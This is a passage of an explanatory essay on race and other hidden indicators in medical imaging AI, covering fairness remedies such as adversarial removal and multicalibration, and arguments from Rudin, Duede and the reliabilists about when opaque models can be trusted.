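| Account | Is the Facebook group a proxy for genes? | Is the ZIP code a proxy for race? |
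|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Yes | No, because it also reflects wealth and income |
| Historical | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional | No | No |

Hellman thinks all three describe real uses of the word, but that it is more important to ask when people should treat an indicator as if it were the protected trait. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects only some traits. In Hellman's view, discrimination depends on what caused a decision rather than on the decider's conscious reasons, so an algorithm can use proxies. Race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them, and an indicator is a proxy if it has a similar meaning.

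This is a plausible view of ZIP codes and support groups, but nobody can apply it to an unnamed pattern of pixels or trace the history of such a pattern. The statistical test is easier to apply, because researchers can check whether a model's score still predicts the outcome among people of the same race. The knee pain network passes, since it predicted pain within each racial group. But the test is lenient, because a score that reflected mostly race and a little real illness would also pass.

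### Race in medical images

Radiologists had widely assumed that they couldn't tell a patient's race from a scan, and that reading scans therefore had nothing to do with race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They trained the networks on several collections of images, mainly chest X-rays from about 209,000 people in three American collections. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The chest X-ray networks did nearly as well on collections they had not been trained on.

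The researchers then tested possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the model was given | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Disease labels only | At most 0.61 |
| Breast density | Density and age only | 0.61 |
| Several of these together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |
| Visible disease | X-rays of patients with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
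| Denser bones | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | About 0.95 |

None of them came close to explaining the result. The networks could still predict race well after a filter had removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole.

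Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features the networks used. They also couldn't be sure that clipping had removed all the bone, and they left out Hispanic and Native American patients. Race is also harder to predict from some other kinds of scan. Cheng and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which networks could identify age and sex but could not reliably predict race.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take and process the images partly explains how models can predict race. Gichoya's team had thought local differences in imaging were an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment could still predict race. Both findings could be right if staff use different settings for different patients on the same machine. Lotter also reports that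 reducing the influence of these settings lowered underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss more disease in some groups than in others. That is encouraging because hospitals can change their imaging settings.

### Recovering race is different from using it

Gichoya and colleagues warned that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race. This went beyond their evidence, because they had not tested whether race changed a diagnosis. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between recognising race and using it in a diagnosis. Suppose a network turns each X-ray into two numbers, u and v, and its final layer diagnoses disease from u + v. If race depends on u − v, anyone who has both numbers can work out the patient's race. But if u and v vary independently and by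 the same amount, u + v is uncorrelated with u − v, so race needn't affect the diagnosis.

Researchers usually test whether a diagnostic network encodes race by freezing it and training a new final layer to predict race from its features. When Glocker's team did this with a network trained to detect disease, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. It was 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with a network that had random weights. The photograph network can't have learned anything about race in X-rays, so a high score on this test mostly shows that X-rays contain information about race and that general-purpose features preserve it.

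The researchers also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone, and the features that best separated diseases were largely unrelated to those that separated racial groups. They found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but acknowledge they could have missed a weak effect.

The networks performed differently for different groups. In one collection, they wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients who had a finding, compared with 20% of white patients. This gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. But the networks still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in white patients (78%). Glocker and colleagues suggest that faulty labels may contribute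 to such gaps. If doctors systematically misdiagnose one group, resampling can't correct the labels.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried removing the information. They used 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital and six existing image models, four trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from elsewhere. From each model's features they subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, and then retrained a classifier for each of ten chest findings:

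dependence on race = AUC with all features − AUC after the subtraction

A classifier could use the features to tell Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUC for the chest findings by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recognise (0.77), lowered it by 0.018. The gap in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069 across nine models, far larger than the drop from removing race, and seemed to follow differences in how common the findings were in each group.

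The subtraction did not remove all the information about race. A more flexible model could still recover race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. A separate test that used nonlinear removal also found that race mattered much less than heart failure.

But a small change in AUC can hide a larger effect on patients. A hypothetical model gives ill patients an average score of 1.5 and healthy patients an average of 0. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the clinic flags everyone above 0.8. Illness is equally common in two groups of equal size. If the model lowers every score in one group by 0.2, it will detect 69% of that group's ill patients instead of 76%. The overall AUC will fall by only about 0.001, and the AUC within each group won't change. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such differences in detection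 to the use of one decision threshold for everyone. So the result from Kim and colleagues is good evidence that race adds little to the ranking of patients, but weaker evidence that it doesn't affect who gets flagged.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks with different methods and settings in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Networks whose features revealed more about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples the paper highlights. This would be expected if the networks used group membership, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a training setting could cause a network to reveal more about a group and, for some other reason, to make more mistakes in that group.

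### Pathology slides and written text

Kun-Hsing Yu's team at Harvard found a similar problem in four standard models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Harvard Medical School quotes Yu as saying that pathologists consider it a "mission impossible" to read a patient's demographics from a slide. Across 20 types of cancer, the models' accuracy differed between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic comparisons, according to the medical outlet ReachMD. The models did worse for African American patients on some lung cancer tasks and for younger patients on some breast cancer tasks. The researchers attribute much of this to small samples from some groups, differing disease rates and subtle molecular differences between tumours.

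Their remedy, FAIR-Path, trains a model to rely less on demographic signals. It reduced the disparities by up to 88.5%, according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. That figure is the best case, so the typical improvement may have been smaller.

Text can also reveal race. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which models distinguished Black from white patients by their clinical notes with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 doctors could not do so from the same notes. But a model that reads text doesn't necessarily use race. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that reads pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. Few of the features that helped it do this also helped predict race. When the researchers removed the shared features, the model's score changed by at most 1.1 percentage points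 in the three largest racial groups.

A language model that gives medical or hiring advice processes names, spelling and phrasing along with the facts of the case. Researchers can change one of these clues, as with edited X-rays, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model screens 1,000 job applications, each submitted once under a name that suggests group A and once under a name that suggests group B. It recommends an interview for 250 applicants under both names, for another 60 only under the group A name, and for 20 only under the group B name. The interview rates are 31% for group A names and 27% for group B names. A language model can answer the same question differently twice, so some answers may have changed by chance, but chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 60 to 20.

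The model's written reasons for its decisions cannot replace this comparison. The model could reject an applicant for lack of experience, and the applicant might really have little. But someone reading that explanation couldn't tell that the model had accepted the same experience from an applicant with a different name.

### Removing group information

Some training methods try to prevent a network from using group membership. In one approach, a second network tries to guess each patient's group from the first network's features, and the first is trained to make those guesses fail. Other methods give more weight to small groups or to whichever group has the largest errors. The aim of the latter is to choose the model f that minimises

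the largest value, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 collections of photographs, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. The methods improved results for the worst-off group only when the training and test data differed in certain ways. Raising accuracy in that group could also worsen other measures, such as the share of positive predictions that were correct.

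The 2024 study tested whether such corrections still work at another hospital. Within the Boston data used for training, several methods nearly closed the gaps between groups without much loss of accuracy. The researchers then tested the same networks on a combined set of images from five other collections. The networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on these images, but the fairer ones were often no fairer. Fairness in Boston correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere for five of the 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, and only weakly positively for another three.

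In another test, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A hospital in Boston could not have predicted this gap from the Stanford results.

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a network using only the original hospital's data. Choosing the network that revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The method that trains a second network to guess the group also had the smallest gaps elsewhere on average. These results are the best evidence for removing group information, but the evidence for race is limited. Only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race, so networks trained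 on one could be tested for racial gaps only on the other.

Removing information about group membership also has drawbacks. For the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85. Sometimes a model should use group membership. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which directly affects the risk of breast cancer.

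### Should a model include race?

The best argument for including race is that leaving it out can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. A model that can't distinguish two groups gives both an average risk, and in the colorectal cancer study, adding race improved the estimates for both. A model might also infer race from other data, in which case leaving out the variable only hides its influence. If race is a named input, people can at least see how much it changes a score and adjust that effect. Glocker and colleagues note that some fairness research finds that using group membership may be desirable or even necessary for a fair model.

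Opponents can accept that race improves predictions and still object to using it. Race often stands in for causes such as poverty and poor access to care, and Yang and colleagues point out that these connections may vary between places and over time. A correction that is right in one city may be wrong in another. It may also be wrong for a well-off Black patient whose circumstances differ greatly from the group's average. If the label is biased, as the cost of care was, adding race makes the model reproduce that bias more accurately. Hellman observes that the law restricts the use of race even when it is rational, because people can have reasons other than accuracy for objecting to unequal treatment.

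The case for including race is strongest when the label measures the same thing in every group and leaving race out would mean missing disease in one of them. A screening programme that checks for cancer directly comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that predicts spending. If developers can measure the underlying cause, such as whether a patient has had earlier screening, they should try that first, and may then find that race adds little.

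Even a hospital that leaves race out of its model has a reason to record it, because without records it can't compare outcomes between groups. Cheng and colleagues describe a trade-off when other data reveal race. The more those data reveal, the more easily researchers can estimate disparities where nobody recorded race, but the more easily an algorithm can discriminate.

### Calibrating within many groups

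A developer can instead require the model's probabilities to be right in many overlapping groups at once, an idea known as multicalibration. For every group g on a list, and every predicted probability p, the requirement is

E[Y | f(x) = p, g] = p

where Y is again 1 for ill people and 0 for others. Suppose a model gives 500 women over 70 a risk of 20%, but 150 of them, or 30%, are ill. The developer raises their estimates to 30%. This changes the averages for all women and for everyone over 70, so the developer checks those groups again, and repeats the process until no group on the list is far off.

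This handles combinations that separate checks by sex and by age would miss, but the groups soon become too small to check reliably. Two sexes, six racial groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. With ten bands of predicted risk, there are 600 averages to check, and a hospital with 10,000 patients has about 17 patients for each. If the true risk is 30%, an average based on 17 people will typically be off by about 11 percentage points by chance, compared with about 2 points for an average based on 500. A developer who corrects every apparent error in the small groups will mostly be fitting noise.

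The requirement also can't guarantee equal error rates in groups with different base rates, so someone still has to decide which matters more.

### Collecting more varied data

With more cases from a small group, a model can estimate that group's risks more precisely, and the hospital can check the results. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the 2024 study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. This avoids some of the problems of moving a model between hospitals, but a small clinic may not have enough patients.

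Models can also do worse in some groups for reasons other than a shortage of data. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work on chest X-rays in which racial disparities were not simply due to having too few patients from the affected groups. If doctors have missed the same disease in a group for years, a model trained on another 10,000 of their diagnoses will reproduce the mistake more precisely. The hospital would need to have experts relabel the images, or use a better test to find out who was ill.

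### Groups that nobody recorded

All of these remedies have trouble with a group that the records don't identify, such as the tea drinkers whose stained teeth made them look like smokers. Training one network so that a second can't predict who drinks tea requires data on who drinks tea. Without that data, a developer also can't add tea drinking as an input or include tea drinkers in a list of groups to calibrate. Calibration might still help indirectly. If most of the tea drinkers live in one town and the hospital records addresses, calibrating by town would correct much of the error, though it would make predictions for the town's other residents slightly less accurate.

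Collecting more varied data might help even if no one names the group. A larger sample would probably include more tea drinkers, and if the raw inputs reveal who they are, a flexible model could learn that stains mean something different for them. Inferring the group would then make the model fairer, although the hospital still couldn't measure how well it worked for tea drinkers.

Most methods for choosing between models need validation data that record each person's group, but *Change is Hard* reports that a simpler rule worked surprisingly well without such data. The rule compares models by their accuracy on the class each predicts worst, for example ill or healthy, and selects the model with the highest figure. This may favour models that do better in a neglected group, but it doesn't identify the group or show how badly the chosen model still performs on it. The paper treats groups absent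 from the training data as a separate and harder problem.

A broad category can also hide a group within it. Many American datasets combine Asian people with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Cheng and colleagues report that a standard method of estimating race from names and addresses put the rate of asthma diagnoses in the combined category at 620 per 10,000 patients. The rate among Pacific Islanders was 1,363, nearly twice the rate among Asian patients. A model could look well calibrated for the combined category and still badly underestimate asthma in Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.23% of all patients in the data.

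Estimating the missing category from other information did not solve this. When Cheng's team trained a model to separate the two groups by name and neighbourhood, it identified 72% of the Asian patients but only 7% of the Pacific Islanders. Training the model also required patients who had already stated their group, so it couldn't have found a group that no form had ever listed.

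## When it is reasonable to rely on a model whose indicators are unknown

A hospital can't check how well a model works for tea drinkers if it never asks who drinks tea, and no list of groups to check will be complete. Anyone who uses a model with unknown indicators therefore accepts some risk that the model will fail in a way nobody thought to test. How much that matters depends on what people do with the model's output.

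### Three uses of a prediction

Researchers can use a model's output as a hint about what to study, and doctors can use it to choose whom to test further. An institution can also make a final decision based on the output alone, such as approving an operation or refusing parole.

| Use | What happens if the model is wrong | What its users need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Researchers waste time on a bad idea | Very little, because separate tests will show whether the idea is true |
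| Choosing whom to test further | Some people have needless tests and others miss a test they needed | That the model chooses better than the current method does, among similar people |
| Deciding the case | People get the wrong treatment or penalty, and the mistake may never come to light | That acting on the output leads to better results than the alternative |

Obermeyer had the second use in mind when he told Scientific American that doctors could benefit from his team's ECG network without believing its predictions. MRI is too expensive and inconvenient for screening whole populations, so doctors need some way to choose whom to scan. An ECG is cheap, and almost any clinic can record one.

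His remark is right about the patients the network flags, because a further test then checks them. It is less convincing about everyone else. Suppose a hospital can scan 100 of its 1,000 patients, and 50 of the 1,000 have a disease. The hospital's old rule would find 20 of the 50, and a network would find 30, including only 14 of the rule's 20. If the hospital switches to the network, the other six go without a scan and no later test corrects the mistake, so the network's output is in effect the final decision for them. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the scans the rule would order and using the network only to add more.

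### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that a network's opacity causes trouble mainly in the context of justification.

One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe knots with both geometric and algebraic quantities, and some suspected that the two were connected but didn't know how. A team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team worked out which three inputs mattered most and guessed a formula relating them to the signature. They then found knots that didn't fit the formula, and corrected it until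 they had a theorem they could prove. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

In Duede's other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared its forecasts with maps of known physical quantities. Three that geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts, although none was among the network's inputs.

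These are good examples of the first use, but the knot case is unusually safe. Its inputs were exact mathematical quantities, so the network could not rely on scanner or hospital markers, and a proof settled the matter. Medical researchers who follow up a pattern found by a network may spend years studying an artefact, and even a real sign needs testing on new patients, but the worst likely result is wasted effort.

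Duede is much stricter when the output itself is the conclusion. He thinks people then usually need access to the network's logic, because success on held-out cases falls short of the standard of justification in most sciences. But he grants that this would change if someone established another good reason to believe a network is reliable, and reliabilists think they have such a reason.

### Trusting a reliable process

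Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical models. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that if it gives the right dose most of the time, staff are justified in believing its next answer. People can find out whether the program is reliable without looking inside it, so they don't need to understand how it works.

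Four kinds of evidence can support relying on a model whose indicators are unknown. Developers can compare the model's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or only an assumption built into the model. They can look at how similar models have succeeded or failed. Experts can judge whether the answers make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that trying to explain an opaque model only moves the problem. If a second program produces a heat map of what the first one is doing, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program. This is a fair criticism of heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a short list of rules that makes the predictions itself, because there is no second program. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, that Durán and Jongsma say trust doesn't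 require transparency but elsewhere in the same article call transparency necessary, though not sufficient.

Reliabilists require more than high accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not come from memorising noise. But that check doesn't show whether the network had found a sign of criminality or some other difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán's main objection is that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't account for. He therefore wants evidence that a model fits into a wider body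 of scientific knowledge and has survived criticism by other researchers.

That requirement is sensible for faces, but it is hard to apply to unknown indicators, which by definition don't yet appear in the scientific literature. A reliabilist could still accept the ECG network because it was trained to predict death rather than a social category, it worked in other countries, and scarring is a plausible cause of the sign it found.

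Durán adds that a model may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. This shows that the program's reputation in American hospitals was not enough reason to rely on it elsewhere, although the local doctors may have been the ones who were wrong.

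Even a justified belief in a prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who accept the prediction can still disagree about the treatment. One gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while the other thinks it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to make the final decision, so their argument supports the second use much more than the third.

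### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Defenders of opaque models often point out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations can also mislead. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with extensive operations because they thought removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

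But the case for such drugs rests on trials that randomly assign some patients to take the drug and others to go without it, so a large enough difference between the groups is very likely to come from the drug. Most tests of models only compare predictions with the records of patients who received the usual care, so they don't show whether patients do better when doctors act on the predictions. The pneumonia networks were accurate on past records, yet a hospital that followed them might have sent home asthma patients who then died.

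The closest equivalent of a drug trial would randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the model, then compare the patients' health. An opaque model that did well in such a trial would deserve about as much trust as lithium. Even then, users should know how it fails. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* takes the reliabilist position that developers should report a program's performance in detail but need not explain its internal operations. It also reports that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning gave details of the errors.

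Véliz and colleagues also point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many models change as they receive new data. Even if a hospital stops updating a model, its patients' circumstances can change. In their example, a model learns that patients from one postal district often have serious cancer, because a factory there releases toxic waste. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model may still treat unclear scans from that district as serious. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and because the patients recover, the unnecessary operations appear to have worked.

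Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not the reliabilists' indicators, can reveal this kind of overtreatment. This is a little unfair, since a reliabilist can also count a trial as evidence of reliability. A trial that ended before the factory closed would also have missed the problem, so the example supports testing models repeatedly more than it supports any single kind of test.

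### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should usually avoid using opaque models for serious decisions. She gives three reasons. When the inputs are meaningful variables, a model that people can read is often about as accurate as one they can't. Explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are unreliable, since an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. People can also find mistakes more easily in a readable model.

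Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, a program that uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, with a list of three rules that an algorithm derived from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. It is also harder to apply wrongly, because it needs only the person's age, sex and number of previous offences. If staff mistype 1% of their answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

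Readable models also make it easier to add facts from outside the data. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who can read the formula knows to consider the charge separately, but a judge given an opaque score can't tell whether the charge has already been counted, and may count it twice or not at all. Doctors face the same difficulty when they know an unusual fact about a patient, a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, and have to decide whether the score already reflects it.

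However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison is a strong argument against secrecy, but it has little bearing on networks that find their own indicators in images.

Rudin argues that if a hidden pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, researchers might also find it with a readable model, provided they build one that can represent it. That condition is hard to meet when nobody knows what the pattern is. A formula can include bone spurs because people have learned to recognise and measure them, but nobody can yet do that for whatever the knee pain network detects.

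Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models do well on "noisy" problems, where people with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models overfit, so many different models are about equally accurate, and some are likely to be simple. She contrasts these problems with recognising objects in pictures, where a photograph of a chair always contains a chair and complex networks dominate.

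Many medical predictions from images fall between these two types. A mammogram doesn't determine whether a woman will develop cancer within five years, so the problem is noisy, but the inputs are pixels. For Rudin's argument to apply, simple models must also be able to approximate the complex ones, and a short formula over pixels probably can't.

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues (2024) started from Mirai, an opaque network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. They built a simpler, readable model around the idea that a difference between the same areas of the left and right breasts is a warning sign. Its AUC for cancer within a year was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and its AUC for cancer within five years was 0.66, compared with 0.71. One nameable indicator therefore accounted for most, but not all, of Mirai's success. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Mirai's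 lead was larger among African American women, at 6% to 9%, so choosing the readable model would worsen predictions more for them.

Other designs compare a new case with a few typical ones. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as the typical cases, so that a doctor can look up their records. This suits the way doctors remember cases. But a network could match two X-rays of arthritic knees because they are equally blurred, and a doctor who saw them side by side might assume that it had matched the arthritis.

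Even with ordinary variables, readable models don't always match the accuracy of opaque ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one built from curves, much like Caruana's pneumonia model. It concludes that keeping the opaque model and adding explanations works well, because predictions reconstructed from the explanations were nearly as accurate. But it also reports that a popular explanation tool is easy to misread. The researchers used the wrong part of the tool's output, which was the obvious part to read, and this reversed the direction of every explanation. They caught the mistake during development and now test the tool on a model whose behaviour they already know to guard against it, but a busy hospital might skip that check.

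A small loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that a less accurate model can lead to better health if doctors and patients use it better. Suppose an opaque model detects 80 of 100 ill patients and doctors act on 70% of its warnings. Then 56 patients get treatment. If a readable model detects only 75 but doctors act on 80% of its warnings, 60 get treatment. The argument is sound, but it depends on how doctors behave. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might keep doctors from trusting a program too much, though they treat this as an open question.

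Rudin has proposed two policies. The stronger one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states her position more strictly, requiring an organisation that uses an opaque model to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Nobody can search every possible readable model, so this would rule out nearly all opaque ones. The weaker policy seems better for images, because it would show how much accuracy people would lose by using a readable model, without assuming that they would lose none.

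### Reasons that people can contest

None of this fully answers the objection that institutions owe people reasons. A common reply is that human decision makers are black boxes too. Durán and Jongsma likewise point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison between models and individual people. Organisations usually make the decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, and they have procedures for giving reasons and correcting mistakes. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that these procedures exist because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. If she is right, the opacity of human minds is a reason to demand explanations for decisions, including those made with models.

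A stated reason lets people point out what the decision maker has missed. The chapter describes an automated assessment for home care that asked whether a person had any foot problems. The assessor recorded none for one person because he or she was an amputee. Anyone who saw this answer given as a reason for refusing care could have corrected it immediately. If an unnamed pattern in the data had lowered the person's score, no one would have had anything specific to dispute.

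Some companies instead tell a rejected loan applicant what would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. This can help the applicant, but Rudin objects that the smallest such change may differ from person to person. This approach is even less useful for images, since nobody can tell a patient how to change a pattern of pixels.

In medicine the issue is less clear, because patients may care more about recovering than about being able to dispute a decision. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems become more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least an initial duty to follow them, even though nobody will be able to understand how the systems produce their results. Durán and Jongsma think patients can still make meaningful choices if the doctor explains the treatments and their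 risks rather than the algorithm. That works for a diagnosis but less well for a recommendation, because, as Véliz and colleagues observe, a program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth.

Reasons for a decision matter because they help people find errors and because giving them shows respect. A sufficiently accurate model with good monitoring could replace reasons if they served only to find errors, but accuracy can never fully replace them if respect matters too. An appeal to a person with the power to change the decision would still help.

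### A clinic chooses between a scale and a network

Suppose a clinic in a farming region sees 1,000 people a year with knee pain and can give 200 of them an MRI scan to look for damage that surgeons can repair. The clinic now uses a written scale to choose who gets a scan. A company offers a network that, in city hospitals, found more of this damage than the scale did. Nobody can name the signs the network uses, and it has not been tested on lifelong farm workers.

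The clinic has good reason to worry about the difference in patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, Mirai scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on a version of AUC for outcomes that occur at different times, in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports that Mirai scored only 0.63 among 3,110 patients in Mexico. Yet the total number of cancers there was almost exactly what the model predicted, so a hospital that checked only the total would have thought the model was working well.

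Each of the main views gives the clinic different advice.

| View | Advice to the clinic now | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a reliable process | Test the network on local patients before relying on it | Good local results, and a plan to keep checking |
| Prefer readable models | Keep the scale and try to build a better one from measured signs | A serious attempt that falls well short of the network |
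| Use opaque models for discovery | Study the knees on which the network and the scale disagree | A sign that people can name and test separately |
| Give people reasons | Don't refuse anyone a scan because of a score that nobody can explain | A real right of appeal, more than higher accuracy |

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Reliabilists expect that a local test will still show how well the network works on next year's patients, and that staff will notice if it starts to fail. Their critics doubt both. The clinic can collect evidence on these points, but evidence can't settle whether it owes a reason to a patient it correctly turned away because of the network's output.

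The clinic could learn a great deal from a one-year trial in which it scores everyone with both tools, uses each tool to select 200 patients, and scans everyone selected. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Chosen by | Patients scanned | Repairable damage found |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 60 |
| Only the network | 80 | 30 |
| Only the scale | 80 | 12 |

The trial needs 80 more scans than usual. With 200 scans, the network alone would have found 90 damaged knees and the scale alone 72. The network would have found 30 that the scale missed, and the scale 12 that the network missed. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A reliabilist would now switch to the network. Rudin would presumably ask whether a formula using carefully measured signs could find most of the 30 knees the scale missed, and Duede's argument would support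 having radiologists look for what those knees have in common.

The 12 patients whom only the scale found are the strongest reason not to switch completely. The clinic could reserve some scans for patients with high scores on the scale. It could also let doctors order a scan for anyone whose case seems unusual, which would give patients a person to appeal to. Doctors would need to do this sparingly, though, because overriding a formula often makes predictions worse.

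The trial gives no information about the 720 people whom neither tool chose, but the clinic could learn about them by scanning 100 at random. If none had repairable damage, the clinic could be fairly confident that the rate among the rest was below 3%. It could repeat a smaller version of this check every year, and whenever it replaced its X-ray machine, to have a chance of noticing if the network began to miss people.

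After such a trial, it would be reasonable to use the network to help choose whom to scan, even if nobody ever identified its indicators. It would not be reasonable to operate based on its score alone, because the trial would show that the network is good at finding damage that a scan can confirm, but not that patients who skip the scan do better after surgery. The clinic would need a randomised trial to find that out, and the surgeon would still need to know which part of the knee to repair.
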